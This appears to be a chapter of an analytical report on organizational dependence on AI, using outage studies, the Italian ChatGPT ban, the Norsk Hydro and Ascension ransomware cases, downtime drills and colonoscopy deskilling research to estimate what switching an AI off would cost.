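Companies seldom publish what they lose when a supplier withdraws a model, but researchers can sometimes measure the effect of an interruption from outside. AI services fail often, usually for a few hours, and Italy once blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. Because users don't choose when these interruptions happen, each one is a natural experiment in which people lose access to AI they would otherwise have kept using.

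The method is to compare output during the interruption with an estimate of what it would have been without it. That estimate comes from the same hours on other days, or from similar people who kept their access. If a team normally closes 100 cases a day and closes 70 on a day when the tool is down, the ratio is 0.7. This ratio directly estimates f in the formula for switch-off cost, the share of the work that the fallback handles.

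Without such a comparison, people can easily exaggerate the effect of an outage. After a brief Claude outage in February 2026, a startup founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The studies below mostly find much smaller effects, but most of them cover a whole population, including people who never used the AI. If a quarter of a group uses it and the group's output falls by 6%, the users' own output has fallen by 24%. Users may also postpone work and catch up later, or switch to another AI. If they switch, the study measures dependence on one supplier rather than on AI.

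### Building software and running it

Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and cloud services between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 disrupted services that developers use for one to 24 hours, at 17 companies with their own AI models. At least one such disruption was under way during 2,215 of the 15,600 hours Wu studied, or about one hour in seven.

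Wu then looked at automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there write programs that profit from small price differences between exchanges (arbitrage), or that buy just before another trader's order and sell just after it (a "sandwich attack"). The blockchain records both the release of a new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could follow the same group of about 9,000 addresses, or accounts, in both activities. These are the estimated effects of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on the number of addresses releasing a new trading program:

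| | Compared with the normal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu attributes this pattern to the stages of software development. An outage during final testing delays a release due that day, while an outage while developers are writing the code delays one due a day or two later. The developers then finish the interrupted work, which would explain the rebound on day three, although the rebound is small enough to be chance. By these estimates, they had made up only about a quarter of the shortfall by that day.

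The same operators released other kinds of programs at nearly the usual rate, so a general problem with the internet or the blockchain is an unlikely cause. The result also held when Wu allowed for simultaneous failures at cloud providers. But the blockchain does not record who uses which AI, so 0.67 is an average over heavy users, light users and people who write their own code.

Meanwhile, the programs already in operation kept trading. Arbitrage ran at 0.99 of its normal rate during outages, and at 1.00 on Base, a second blockchain. It continued because an AI can write an arbitrage bot but is too slow to run it. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every twelve seconds, and a successful bot decides within milliseconds, whereas a request to a language model in the cloud takes several seconds.

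One kind of trade, liquidations, did fall during outages, to between about a fifth and a half of the usual rate, depending on the comparison. In a liquidation, a trader repays part of a risky loan and receives the borrower's collateral at a discount. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the outages may have happened on quiet days. Wu tested several explanations for the drop but left the question unresolved.

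These traders depended on AI to build their software but not to run it, though the question about liquidations remains open. A company that uses AI only to write software can turn it off and keep serving its customers with the software it already has. It loses new features and repairs, which may hardly matter for a day but could matter a great deal after six months. A company whose AI answers customers' questions loses part of its service immediately. A single value of f describes the second company fairly well, but for the first company f would have to fall over time.

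Managers who fear that a coding AI is unsafe should therefore find it comparatively easy to stop using it for a few days while they investigate. However, the code it has already written will keep running. If they suspect that the AI has put flaws into their software, they will also need to inspect the software, and they may want another AI to help, as Hugging Face did after the attack on its servers.

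### Support agents who kept their speed

People may keep some of what they gained from an AI after they lose access to it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. The agents followed fewer than half of the suggestions, but the tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%.

Sometimes the tool failed for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month worked about as fast as they had before they got it, while those who had used it for three months worked faster than they had before. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had usually ignored them. Apparently the agents who followed the suggestions had learned better answers from the tool.

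*The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats this as evidence against deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided. It is reasonable evidence for this tool, but the estimates are imprecise. Agents seemed to have improved even more during outages than when the tool was working, which suggests those chats were different or easier. The study also measured how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the customers' problems.

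The support agents probably kept more of their speed than Wu's programmers because they had stayed involved in the work, reading each suggestion, deciding whether to use it and seeing how the customer reacted. Someone who asks an AI for a whole program may see only whether it runs.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. Two studies used the ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. Both used public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare users in Italy with users in nearby countries. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no overall effect on output, while *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a clear drop.

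| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the ban studied | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user produced anything that day | How much a user produced that week |
| All users | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Slightly more output | Down 15.2% |
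| More experienced users | No clear change | No clear change |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found one overall loss. The share of users who closed an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day fell by about a third, though from a base of only 1.4%. They suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing down less experienced programmers by giving them code with errors they could not spot.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days were too short to show the broader effects. This cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, because output in their own data was already down 7.9% in the first week, which includes those four days. The measure of output does not explain it either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they measured the amount of activity.

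The studies' different definitions of experience may explain part of the conflict between them. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half of their sample, as less experienced. Bonabi and colleagues looked at the newest quarter. Real beginners may have needed ChatGPT while people with a few years' practice were better off without it. But that would not explain the different results among all users, which remain unexplained.

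Kreitmeir and Raschky write that programmers could still use Claude and Google's Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues give launch dates showing that neither had yet been released in Italy, which is more convincing. Bonabi and colleagues also looked for signs that programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that the ban did not affect, and found none. Some people got around the ban, judging by the jump Kreitmeir and Raschky found in searches for software that hides a user's location. Both studies may therefore understate the effect of a complete loss of access.

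Financial analysts in Italy also seem to have relied on ChatGPT. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) compared them with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped write them, as one would expect if the loss of ChatGPT was the cause.

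*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) covers eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average during those outages, according to SMU, Cheng's university in Singapore. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports a similar drop of 5.6% in trading by individual investors. Unlike Wu's bots, these people were apparently using AI while they decided what to trade. But trading volume is a poor measure of loss, because an investor who waits an hour for ChatGPT to return may be no worse off.

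These 2023 studies all describe a chatbot less than a year old. Its users had recently done the same work without it, and it could not carry out long tasks by itself as coding agents now do. The results are better evidence that dependence can develop within months than of how dependent users are today.

### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people cope without language models, which counts of output do not show. The researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to give up the models for four working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The results cover ten people, six of them students.

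Many participants postponed tasks until the study was over, dropped them, or accepted lower quality instead of replacing the AI with a manual method. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct emails to a professor, decided that imperfect English would do. An English teacher who had underestimated how long it took to find materials changed schedules or worked overtime.

These reactions make f harder to measure. A manager who counts finished tasks after four days would miss the lower quality and the overtime, and so overestimate how well the department copes without AI. The postponed tasks have the opposite effect, because they look like lost output even though staff might have found another way to do them if they had known the AI was not coming back.

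Participants also hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they feared being a burden. When they did ask, some found people more useful than the AI. Several felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own. An organization may therefore recover some lost capacity as people start consulting one another again, but four days is too short to tell how much.

The study cannot show how common any of this is, because Oh and colleagues chose people who scored as dependent on language models and did not measure how much anyone produced. The study is useful because it describes what a fall in output can consist of.

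### Unable or unwilling

People may avoid working without AI because they can't do the work or because they don't want to. The most detailed evidence of this comes from a trial by METR (2026), which recruited 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose over 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR then compared how long the tasks took with and without AI.

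In an earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new trial, which began that August, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the ten returning developers and 4% less among the new recruits. Neither new estimate rules out that AI made no difference. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because so many developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the true speedup is likely larger than estimated.

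Most of these developers were probably unwilling rather than unable to work without AI. Half of them had at least ten years' experience. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which implies that the developer could do them without AI. These times are the developer's own estimates, and METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. Separately, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code, and treated this as a soft upper bound.

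Higher pay can persuade people who are unwilling to work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it believes this contributed to the refusals, though less than the developers' higher expectations of AI. An employer who turned off an AI for safety reasons could also tell the staff to work without it. They might complain and press for its return, but the work would continue. If the staff were unable to do the work without AI, neither pay nor orders would help until somebody had trained or hired replacements.

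For an organization, though, working too slowly can amount to being unable to do the work. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week, and a case takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without. They finish 200 cases a week with AI but only 20 without it, even though all ten can do the job unaided. If the organization must handle at least 100 cases a week to provide its essential services, it cannot safely turn off the AI, even if its staff are willing.

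Some people are unable to do certain work without AI tools. One student in the diary study had never done one kind of coding task without ChatGPT, doubted that it was possible, and had little wish to learn. The student would have declined to take part in the study if such an assignment had been due that week. A junior developer used to copying code back and forth reported being unable to catch a bug.

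People who cannot do a task without AI may never have had the skill to do it. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) followed 5,838 developers and found that adopting Claude Code led them to use 0.83 more programming languages on average and contribute to more projects. A company may therefore gain a useful program in a language that none of its staff could work in unaided. Quispe did not test what happens when these developers lose the AI, but some of them would presumably struggle to maintain what they had built.

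### Whether dependence is growing

AI use is growing, including in critical industries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of surveyed financial firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of AI uses that came from outside suppliers rose from 17% to a third, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, so more of these firms' AI could become unavailable because of someone else's decision. In an April 2026 letter announcing the next survey, the Bank of England said AI use was moving into areas that matter more for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment and trading.

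There is less evidence on how well firms have prepared to stop their AI systems. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT auditing and cybersecurity. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 90% of them said employees at their organization used AI. According to ISACA, only 12% said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

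These answers mostly concern who has the authority to stop the AI and the technical means of doing so. To learn about dependence, a survey would have to ask when staff last worked without the AI and how much they got done. The 12% figure also covers only one year, so it does not show whether preparation is keeping up with use.

Rising use of AI doesn't prove rising dependence on it, because much of what people do with AI is extra work that they could drop without harm. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that successive AI coding tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and output at the last stage by only 30%. If these developers lost the tools and went back to their earlier pace, commits would fall by 64% but output at the last stage by only 23%. A manager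 who judged dependence by the amount of AI-assisted activity would greatly overestimate what the company would lose.

Experience with an AI can reduce dependence on it, as seems to have happened among the support agents. Dependence can also grow while use stays the same, for example when the last employee who knows the manual procedure retires.

The best evidence of growing dependence on AI would come from measuring the same kind of interruption repeatedly. METR's two trials come close to this, and developers were more reluctant to work without AI in the second, but the pay was also lower. Wu compared outages in the same months of 2025 and 2026 and found almost the same drop in new trading programs on the day of a disruption, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a large change in either direction. It might also miss growing dependence on AI in general if more developers in 2026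 could switch to another provider when their usual one failed.

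## Going back to manual work: Norsk Hydro and hospitals

Few organizations have had to work without AI for weeks, but many have had to work without their computers. One common cause is ransomware, software that encrypts an organization's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, in March 2019 and Ascension, one of the largest hospital chains in the United States, in May 2024. Both had to do much of their work by hand for more than a month.

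### A shutdown at three in the morning

Hydro's staff discovered the attack just after midnight on March 19. Salviotti, Abbatemarco and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Leadership Competencies in Cyber Crisis Management*, report that at about 3 a.m. the head of infrastructure decided independently to shut down 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers. Many of Hydro's systems were healthy when they were shut down. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22* explains that the company did this to contain the virus and had to clean the infected parts of its network before it could reopen the rest.

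Hydro depended heavily on its systems, yet it stopped them within hours and accepted the loss. This seems to be only weak evidence against the organizational thesis, because the virus would probably have disabled many more of the computers anyway, so Hydro had little to lose by stopping them. Somebody who suspects an AI of misbehaving usually has a harder choice, because the AI is still doing useful work.

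### Which plants kept producing

Hydro's energy and alumina businesses ran normally from the first day, according to Norsk Hydro's *Hydro subject to cyber attack*. The smelters also produced normally, though workers did more by hand. The company reported temporary stoppages in the two businesses that shape the metal, Rolled Products and Extruded Solutions. By March 22 Rolled Products had normal output, but Extruded Solutions, Hydro's largest business, took longer. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) and Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019) trace its recovery:

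| Date in 2019 | Output of Extruded Solutions, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| March 22 | About 50% |
| March 28 | 80–85% in three units; 40–50% in the Building Systems unit, up from 20% the day before |
| April 12 | 85–90% on average |

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, based on interviews with two Hydro managers, explains that most factories could carry on for a while because production did not depend directly on the company's shared IT platform. But they lacked information. A smelter presumably makes much the same metal from one day to the next, but Extruded Solutions makes tailored parts for more than 30,000 customers. BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019) reported that the chief financial officer, Eivind Kallevik, saw finding each customer's order and the recipe for fulfilling it as the critical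 issue.

A recent printout could keep a plant running. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the IT system printed all the orders every Monday morning and put them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the printouts were only a day old, and the factory operated almost as usual. Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a team in Hamburg that relied on a list of 16,000 spare parts it had printed months earlier. British staff took orders by fax and drew plans with pencil and ruler. Elsewhere, employees searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. In Denmark, the IT team substituted a new system instead of going back to manual work. It bought a server and 25 PCs and quickly wrote the system for the factory floor.

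Printed orders don't help if nobody can run the machine. Some of Hydro's equipment was so automated that nobody in the workforce had experience of running it manually, according to Halvor Molland, the head of communications. Retired employees came back to help. Molland thinks newspapers went too far when they wrote that pensioners had saved Hydro, and the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* reported that in many cases production lines had to stop. Hydro also found that it had removed a few too many manual controls and should restore them on some machines. Hydro was lucky in its timing, because a company can call on retired staff for only a limited number of years after it automates their work.

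### What the attack cost Hydro

Molland said most of the group went without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Norsk Hydro reported that operations had largely returned to normal by the end of June, while the BBC wrote at about that time that full recovery was still many months away. These accounts are probably compatible, since a plant can reach normal output long before IT staff finish rebuilding its systems.

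Norsk Hydro (2019) estimated that the attack cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner in the first full week, mostly through lost margins and volumes in Extruded Solutions. Norsk Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* put the cost for the whole year at 650 to 750 million kroner, about a fifth of the company's underlying operating profit. Its later summary, *Cyber-attack on Hydro*, gives a total of about 800 million. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, put it at about $71 million. Insurers had covered 187 million kroner by the end of 2019.

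Close to half of the year's cost thus came in the first week. The formula for switch-off cost does not account for this, because it holds f, the fallback's share of the work, constant. If Extruded Solutions had run at 50% of normal output for the 25 days to April 12, it would have lost over 12 days' production. If output instead rose steadily between the dates in the table, the company lost six or seven days' worth. An organization that judges by the first few days may therefore overestimate the cost of a long stop.

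Output figures also don't reflect some of the disruption. Kallevik said keeping production near normal took a lot of extra effort from staff. Invoices went out late, and Hydro postponed its quarterly report.

### Ascension's 37 days

An extrusion plant can stand idle until somebody finds the order, but a hospital has to keep treating the patients it already has. Ascension had about 140 hospitals when it detected a ransomware attack on May 8, 2024. Ascension's *Cybersecurity Event Update* says the company restored electronic health records in its first region by May 29 and in its last on June 14, 37 days after it detected the attack. Like Hydro, hospitals under attack may also have to decide whether to shut down their own systems. Fortune (2024) noted that IT staff typically take records and scheduling systems offline to keep ransomware from spreading.

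Ascension's staff switched to downtime procedures, which hospitals prepare in advance for working without their computers. They kept records on paper, and ordered tests, dispensed medication and shared information by hand. The hospitals stayed open, but GBH's *How the Ascension cyberattack is disrupting care at hospitals* (2024) reported that some emergency patients had to go elsewhere and that Ascension postponed some non-emergency procedures.

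More than a dozen doctors and nurses told reporters that patient care had suffered. In KFF Health News' *Experts*, Marvin Ruckle, a nurse in Wichita, says he nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. A doctor in Detroit said a man ended up on a ventilator after a paperwork mix-up led staff to give him another patient's narcotic. A nurse in Michigan said a woman with low blood sugar died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never came. Privacy laws prevented the reporters from checking these accounts against medical records, and Ascension said it was confident that its care remained good.

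Experience with paper helped less than one might expect. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse, had charted on paper for about half of her career. She said hospitals then had systems for getting written orders to other departments quickly, but "those have all gone away". Butler's fictional treatise predicted much the same for a society that suddenly lost steam power. People can't return to the old way of working just by giving up the new one, because they have also dismantled the arrangements it depended on.

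Manual work also takes more people. Nurses in Kansas asked for extra colleagues, and at one Michigan hospital at least 125 employees signed a petition to temporarily reduce elective surgery and non-emergency admissions. Treating fewer patients is a kind of fallback, since it can make a slow process safe.

Ascension's accounts give some idea of the cost. According to Ascension's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, patient volume in May and June was about 8–12% lower than a year earlier. If the whole drop fell within the 37 days, volume during the outage was down by about 13–20%. Subtracting the company's ten-month results from its full-year results shows what happened to its finances:

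| Monthly average | July 2023 to April 2024 | May and June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient revenue | $2.24 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Operating expenses | $2.49 billion | $2.57 billion |
| Loss from recurring operations | $8 million | $665 million |

Revenue fell by 24%, much more than the number of patients, while expenses rose by 3%. The postponed procedures were probably among the better-paid ones. Two other factors also contributed to the fall in revenue. The earlier months included a one-time government payment, and a separate attack on a company that processes medical claims had disrupted billing since February. Even so, Ascension's fallback looks much better when measured by patient numbers than by money, and neither figure includes the harm its staff described.

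Deaths would be a better measure of that harm. KFF Health News reports that hospital patients are more likely to die during a cyberattack, according to researchers at the University of Minnesota. Mistakes and delays may not explain the whole increase, because when a hospital postpones routine operations, the patients it still admits are sicker on average. A study can avoid much of this problem by following patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected their admission.

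### How a downtime drill works

Ascension said its teams were trained for such disruptions, but Ruckle said he "had no training" for the attack. Both may be right if the training covered only shorter failures or if not everyone received it. John Clark, a pharmacy manager at the University of Michigan's health system, said most emergency plans cover downtimes of one to three days. Ascension did not respond when reporters asked whether it had prepared for anything longer.

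A downtime drill can expose such gaps in advance. Planners first decide which systems to take away and from whom. At Ascension, some phones and the ordering of tests failed along with the records, so a drill that removed only the records would have been too easy. On a ward with real patients, planners can leave the system running where only a supervisor can see it. The staff work on paper, and the supervisor steps in if somebody is about to give the wrong dose. Planners can also use invented patients, or switch the system off in an office where mistakes do little harm.

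If managers announce the drill, staff can print lists and prepare forms, so the result shows how they cope at their best. An unannounced drill also tests the first hour, when somebody has to notice the failure, declare downtime and find the paper. It is more dangerous, so managers may prefer to announce the week but not the hour. The timing can greatly affect the result. The binder at Lichtervelde was less than a day old when the attack came, but by Friday it would have lacked four days of orders.

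A drill should use the staff and forms that the department would have in a real emergency. A drill on an ordinary night shift, with new employees and a realistic number of prescriptions, might have shown that the medication record was hard to read. If managers bring in ten extra nurses for the day, they will measure a value of f that they can't count on later.

The hardest part of planning a drill is deciding how long it should last. A four-hour drill will reveal missing forms, but not what happens in the third week, when people are tired and paper has piled up. Managers can rehearse that stage around a table, starting from an imagined day 20. This is cheaper, but it depends on their guesses about what would have gone wrong by then. Somebody must also have the authority to end a live drill as soon as a patient is in danger.

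When the system comes back, the staff have to enter everything they wrote down, resolve conflicts and make sure nobody gives the same dose twice. If a ward writes 400 orders during an eight-hour drill and each takes three minutes to enter and check, that adds 20 hours of work. At the same rate, 37 days of continuous downtime would add about 2,200 hours, more than one person works in a year. When Ascension restored its records in June, it warned that information from the downtime might be temporarily missing from patients' online accounts. It expected to file insurance claims for some of those patients until the last quarter of 2024.

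### Whether drills help

Hydro's managers believe that their drills helped. The company had practiced for a cyberattack and made detailed plans, which Molland said let it respond in an organized way, although nobody had imagined an attack on this scale. Salviotti and colleagues, who analyzed public interviews with three of the managers, instead found widespread technical and organizational unpreparedness before the attack. A drill can prepare executives to assemble quickly and keep employees informed without preparing plant workers to do without their order book. The Lichtervelde plant kept running because one manager habitually printed the orders, a practice unrelated to any drill.

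Neither case includes a comparison of units that had drilled with similar units that had not. Ascension's hospitals would suit this comparison because they all belonged to the same company and suffered the same attack. Researchers could check whether hospitals with recent drills had fewer medication errors and shorter delays. Without such a comparison, the best argument for drills is that they uncover particular faults that people can then correct, such as an unreadable form. It is uncertain how much this improves performance over five weeks.

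Organizations may also neglect drills. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that no federal rule required American hospitals to prepare for cyberattacks on their electronic systems. ISACA's poll suggests that few organizations regularly test how they would shut down AI.

Live tests can cause outages. In November 2026 Microsoft 365, the bank Chase and United Airlines suffered outages, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped every departure in the United States for four hours. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, attributes that week's failures to routine work on live systems, including a disaster-recovery test, and notes that the organizations themselves said none was an attack. Mir (2026), in *Outage Chaos*, adds Apple and some courts, and blames reliance on a few large providers. These outages tested dependence on ordinary computing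 more than on AI. Still, the halt to all departures suggests that the agency had no slower method it trusted to handle them safely.

### What carries over to AI

Losing an AI should be easier in one respect than what Hydro and Ascension went through. Staff would normally keep their records, phones and ordinary software, as well as the control screens and alarms in a factory. They would lose the AI's recommendations and any work it did by itself.

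Getting an AI back could be harder than restoring Hydro's systems. Hydro rebuilt them from its own backups, but a company can't do this with a model that runs on a supplier's computers. It can switch to another supplier, if that one is working. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) describes overlapping disruptions at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September 2026, which lasted two to three hours. During the overlap, a company that had planned to switch between these suppliers might have had to rely on its staff instead.

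Paper can replace a records system because people can write the information down beforehand. Some of what AI produces can be saved the same way. If an AI plans a warehouse's deliveries for the week, somebody can print the plan every morning, as the sales manager at Lichtervelde did with the orders. But if the AI judges each new case as it arrives, there is no output to print in advance. People then have to make the judgments themselves, and they may have lost the skill by relying on the AI.

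Some work was never done by hand because it became affordable only with AI. For example, a hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. At five minutes per claim, checking them all by hand would take over 100 full-time employees. The insurer used to employ five, who checked one claim in twenty. Now an AI checks every claim. If the insurer switched the AI off, it couldn't check every claim by hand, but it could go back to checking a sample.

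Whether that is good enough depends on what else the insurer has changed since adopting the AI. If it has kept its old safeguards, it is no worse off than before. But if it started paying claims immediately because it relied on the AI to catch fraud, checking only one claim in twenty would let most of the fraud through, and the insurer would have to slow its payments as well.

Planning a fallback for such work means deciding in advance what to give up. The staff at the Michigan hospital wanted to postpone elective surgery so that they could care safely for everyone else. An organization that uses AI could likewise list the services it must continue, the volume its people can handle, and the work it would drop. Managers should choose the work to drop carefully, because customers or other departments may have come to rely on it since the AI took it on.

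### Proving the fallback first

A stricter approach is to require a plant or hospital to prove that people can run it without AI before AI takes over essential work. Some AI safety advocates have suggested a version for chemical plants in which staff would have to operate for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed limits on safety and quality. Written rules would tell the operators at the controls when to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice, for example if its sensor data were corrupted or its adjustments made the plant unstable, and the operators could do this on their own authority. The plant would also set a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, for reaching stable manual operation. Afterwards, the AI would return first as an adviser, while people kept running the plant and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

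This test is much better than asking managers whether they could cope. It would have shown Hydro which machines nobody could run by hand, and it gives operators a clear right to stop the AI. But 72 hours is short compared with Ascension's 37 days or Hydro's six to eight weeks. Ideally, the test would last as long as the plant would need to install a replacement. Few companies would agree to a two-month test, so the rest has to be estimated from the three-day result. That estimate could be wrong in either direction, because Extruded Solutions improved greatly after its third day, while a hospital's staff might become exhausted.

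Even a three-day test is expensive. A service worth $1 million a day, as in the earlier example, would lose $2.1 million if its staff could do only 30% of the work without AI. If fixing the problems the test revealed raised that share to 80%, the organization would save $30 million in a 60-day stop. Leaving aside the cost of the fixes, the test would pay for itself if the chance of such a stop were above 7%. This partly answers Croy's complaint that nobody can tell how much flexibility to buy, but managers would still have to estimate the chance of a long stop and how much the test would improve their fallback.

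Few organizations have publicly documented a drill in which they switched off AI itself. METR's trial and the South Korean diary study come closest, but they studied individuals working without AI rather than an essential service. Some hospitals and plants may hold such drills privately. Hospitals and plants that already rehearse computer downtime could add an AI drill at little expense by switching off only the AI for a few hours.

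## Keeping human skill: endoscopists and pilots

A downtime drill shows whether staff can do the work without an AI that day. Whether they still can five years later depends on how much of it they do unaided in the meantime and on who has left. The best evidence comes from airline pilots and from doctors who examine the bowel, because both have kept their jobs while a machine took over part of the work.

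### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who also loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process by the time the operator takes over, so the task requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants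 of the time were "riding on" skills that former manual operators had and later generations would never acquire.

Switching off an AI deliberately is easier than this in one respect, because managers can often choose a quiet moment and give staff time to learn the current state of the work, much as manual operators used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. But the staff then have to handle every case, easy or hard, for as long as the AI is off.

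### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. It was turned on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

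The endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

On days when the tool was on, the rate was 25.3%. Judging by these figures, the centers would have found about 11% fewer patients with adenomas if they had switched the AI off for good. A manager who relied on the 28.4% rate from before the centers had the AI would have expected no drop.

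There are several reasons to doubt that the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of the patients. At the center with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12 percentage points, and some of that may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The study also had no similar centers without AI for comparison.

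Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, their habits had changed more than their skill, and they might recover quickly once they knew the AI was not coming back. It is also unclear whether patients were worse off, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

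In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result as "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who trust the AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

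### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The most direct test since then found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

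| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. This would be good news for anyone who wants to turn an AI off, because people would do better after a few weeks than on the first day.

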